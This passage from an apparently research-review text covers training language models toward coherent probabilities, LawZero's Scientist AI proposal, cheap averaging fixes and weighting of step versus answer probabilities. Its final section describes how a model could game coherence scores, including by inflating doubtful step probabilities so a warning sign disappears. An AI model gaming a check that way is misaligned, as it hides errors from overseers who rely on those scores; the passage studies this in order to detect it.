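profit = |p(claim) + p(negation) − 1| / 2 or |p(format 1) − p(format 2)| / 2

In the first experiment, the median profit on negations fell to 0.003, from 0.331 for a model trained only on facts. But two of the four training runs produced models that were coherent but didn't track the truth, and their accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Some of these models gave everything a probability near 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the facts.

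The second experiment added a squared-error penalty on statements whose truth was known. The table shows averages over ten runs for each trained model, and the results for the original model.

| | Original model | Trained on facts only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
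| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The two penalties made the model much more coherent without clearly changing its accuracy, since the two trained models differed in accuracy by less than the variation between runs. In a further experiment, the squared-error penalty alone cut the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit between formats, so the reduction between formats under both penalties came from the bettor.

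The same approach worked on a second small model, Phi-3.5, reaching 82.2% accuracy on new facts, compared with 77.6% for training on facts alone. With a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed. Four later runs with either a weaker bettor's penalty or a stronger squared-error penalty did not collapse, but that is too few to show that these changes reliably prevent it.

The most relevant result for step-by-step reasoning is about conjunctions, which the first experiment tested but didn't train on. The average profit on them was 0.069 after training with the bettor and 0.070 in the original model. Training on facts alone had raised it to 0.118, so training with the bettor may have prevented some harm, but learning to handle negations and rewordings didn't make the model better at conjunctions. A model probably has to be trained directly on steps and answers for their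 probabilities to agree.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their measure as a training reward, but this is still a proposal. The measure scores a whole set of answers exactly, without a learned reward model.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Coherence is part of a larger safety proposal from the nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It would be trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a fixed starting distribution on all the training data. The training penalty must be zero when every probability matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Since the posterior is a probability distribution, a predictor with zero penalty would also be coherent.

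The predictor could give an answer's probability directly, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be fast but possibly incoherent. Alternatively, a second model, the Explainer, could propose intermediate claims. The predictor would then give a probability to each claim and to the answer given that claim, and average the answer's probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its claim. For the coherent model that was unsure who wrote the novel, the Explainer would propose the two authors, and the weighted average would give Ireland a probability of 0.64. The penalty would push the direct probability towards the same number. Potash devised the test of total probability to see whether ordinary models already behave this way.

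Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation which looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must break a consistency rule, so training would penalise it. But a set of false claims can be consistent, so the data have to rule it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting distribution is bad, and that a real predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution over so many claims.

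No results yet show whether the method works. The paper specifies what the penalty and the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for preparing the data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

### Cheaper measures

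Most users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it for several estimates at once and average them. One reason to try this is that the average of a person's repeated guesses can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang asked models for five estimates and a weight for how likely each was to be correct. For the claim that the birdwatcher Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a club, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. When asked for a single number, it had given 2%.

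The method did little good overall. Of the 45 tests Jhang planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction. Only one effect exceeded the smallest size the plan treated as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with an exact Bayesian answer. It also widened the gap between answers to two framings of the same question by 3.88 points. Once the model had produced its estimates and weights, using the weights instead of a plain average changed these figures by less than 0.07 points. The harm therefore came from asking for the weights, perhaps because the request changed the estimates.

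Asking for the probabilities of three options in one reply and rescaling them to total 100% didn't produce a confirmed gain in accuracy either. A short written calculation worked best on the Bayesian problems, bringing the error close to zero. However, all the numbers are given in those problems, while a model judging its own steps has to estimate them.

Averaging repeated answers is safer, because the average of several sets of probabilities can't be more incoherent than the sets are on average, and it may be much less so. If a model gives an event and its complement probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 in one answer and 0.5 and 0.4 in another, the averages are a coherent 0.5 and 0.5. But averaging removes only errors that vary between answers, so it did little for GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeated its answer. Another easy repair is to rescale a model's probabilities for the possible first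 answers so that they add up to 1, but Potash found that this reduced the average gap between direct and composed probabilities by a quarter at most.

Of these measures, showing the model all the related questions together improves coherence the most, as it did for the stock forecasts. The same approach could be applied to reasoning by showing a model its own 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, explaining why they conflict and asking it to revise them. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether the revised numbers would be more accurate. They might not be, because the model could make them agree by changing whichever number is easiest to change.

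### Which probability should change

Projection treats every number as equally reliable, which is rarely the best assumption. Suppose the direct probability of an answer is 0.80 and the composed probability is 0.60, and past questions show that the direct one is typically off by 0.1 and the composed one by 0.2. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average gives the direct probability four times the weight:

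(4 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.60) / 5 = 0.76

Two estimates from the same model probably have correlated errors, so the best weights for combining them may differ from the best weights for estimates with unrelated errors. Finding the best weights requires questions with known answers, although detecting the incoherence doesn't.

The weights also have to be specific to the model, since Potash found that when the two probabilities differed widely, the composed one was usually more accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and usually less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5. The same data can show which part of a decomposition has the larger error. In such cases, DeepSeek V4-Pro's probabilities for the hidden fact, which plays the role of a first step, had an average error of 1.06 in log-odds, compared with 0.63 for its probabilities for the outcome given that fact. For this model, a repair should change the first step's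 probability the most.

Sometimes the text of the solution gives a reason to trust the step probabilities more than the answer's probability, or the reverse. If the model has checked its answer by substitution, as in the equation example, the step probabilities should change. If the model has assumed something it was never told, the doubtful step is better evidence, so the answer's probability should fall.

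### Gaming a coherence score

A model's probabilities can score well on coherence without indicating which claims are true. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim passes the tests for complements, rewordings and total probability, but fails the product test because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. A model that gives 1 to every claim passes the product test but fails the one for complements. Combining several kinds of test therefore catches both models, but it won't catch a model that gives each claim 0 or 1 according to a consistent, false account of the world.

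Some of the apparent coherence of larger models may be of this kind. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence within a single format in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But nearly all of the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even for claims about invented things, many of which warranted a probability of about 0.5.

A model trained to close the gap between its step and answer probabilities can also do so by raising the step probabilities. If it gives its two steps 0.9 and 0.8 and its answer 0.95, it could raise the steps to 0.98 and 0.97, which multiply to about 0.95. The probabilities would then agree, but the low score that might have warned someone about the second step would be gone. Even Conditional Reward Modeling, which calculates the answer's probability from the steps, worked well only with labels marking the first mistake.

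Paleka and colleagues suggested an adversary that looks for the checks a model is most likely to fail, so that the model can't just learn a fixed list. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version, a small network that chose among four real bets and four worthless ones without being told which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the real ones, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against an exact calculation. This kind of adversary finds only inconsistencies, so catching confident, consistent errors requires questions with known answers. Questions about invented people and places are also easy to add. If a model is as confident about these as about real ones, its confidence doesn't reflect knowledge of the subject.
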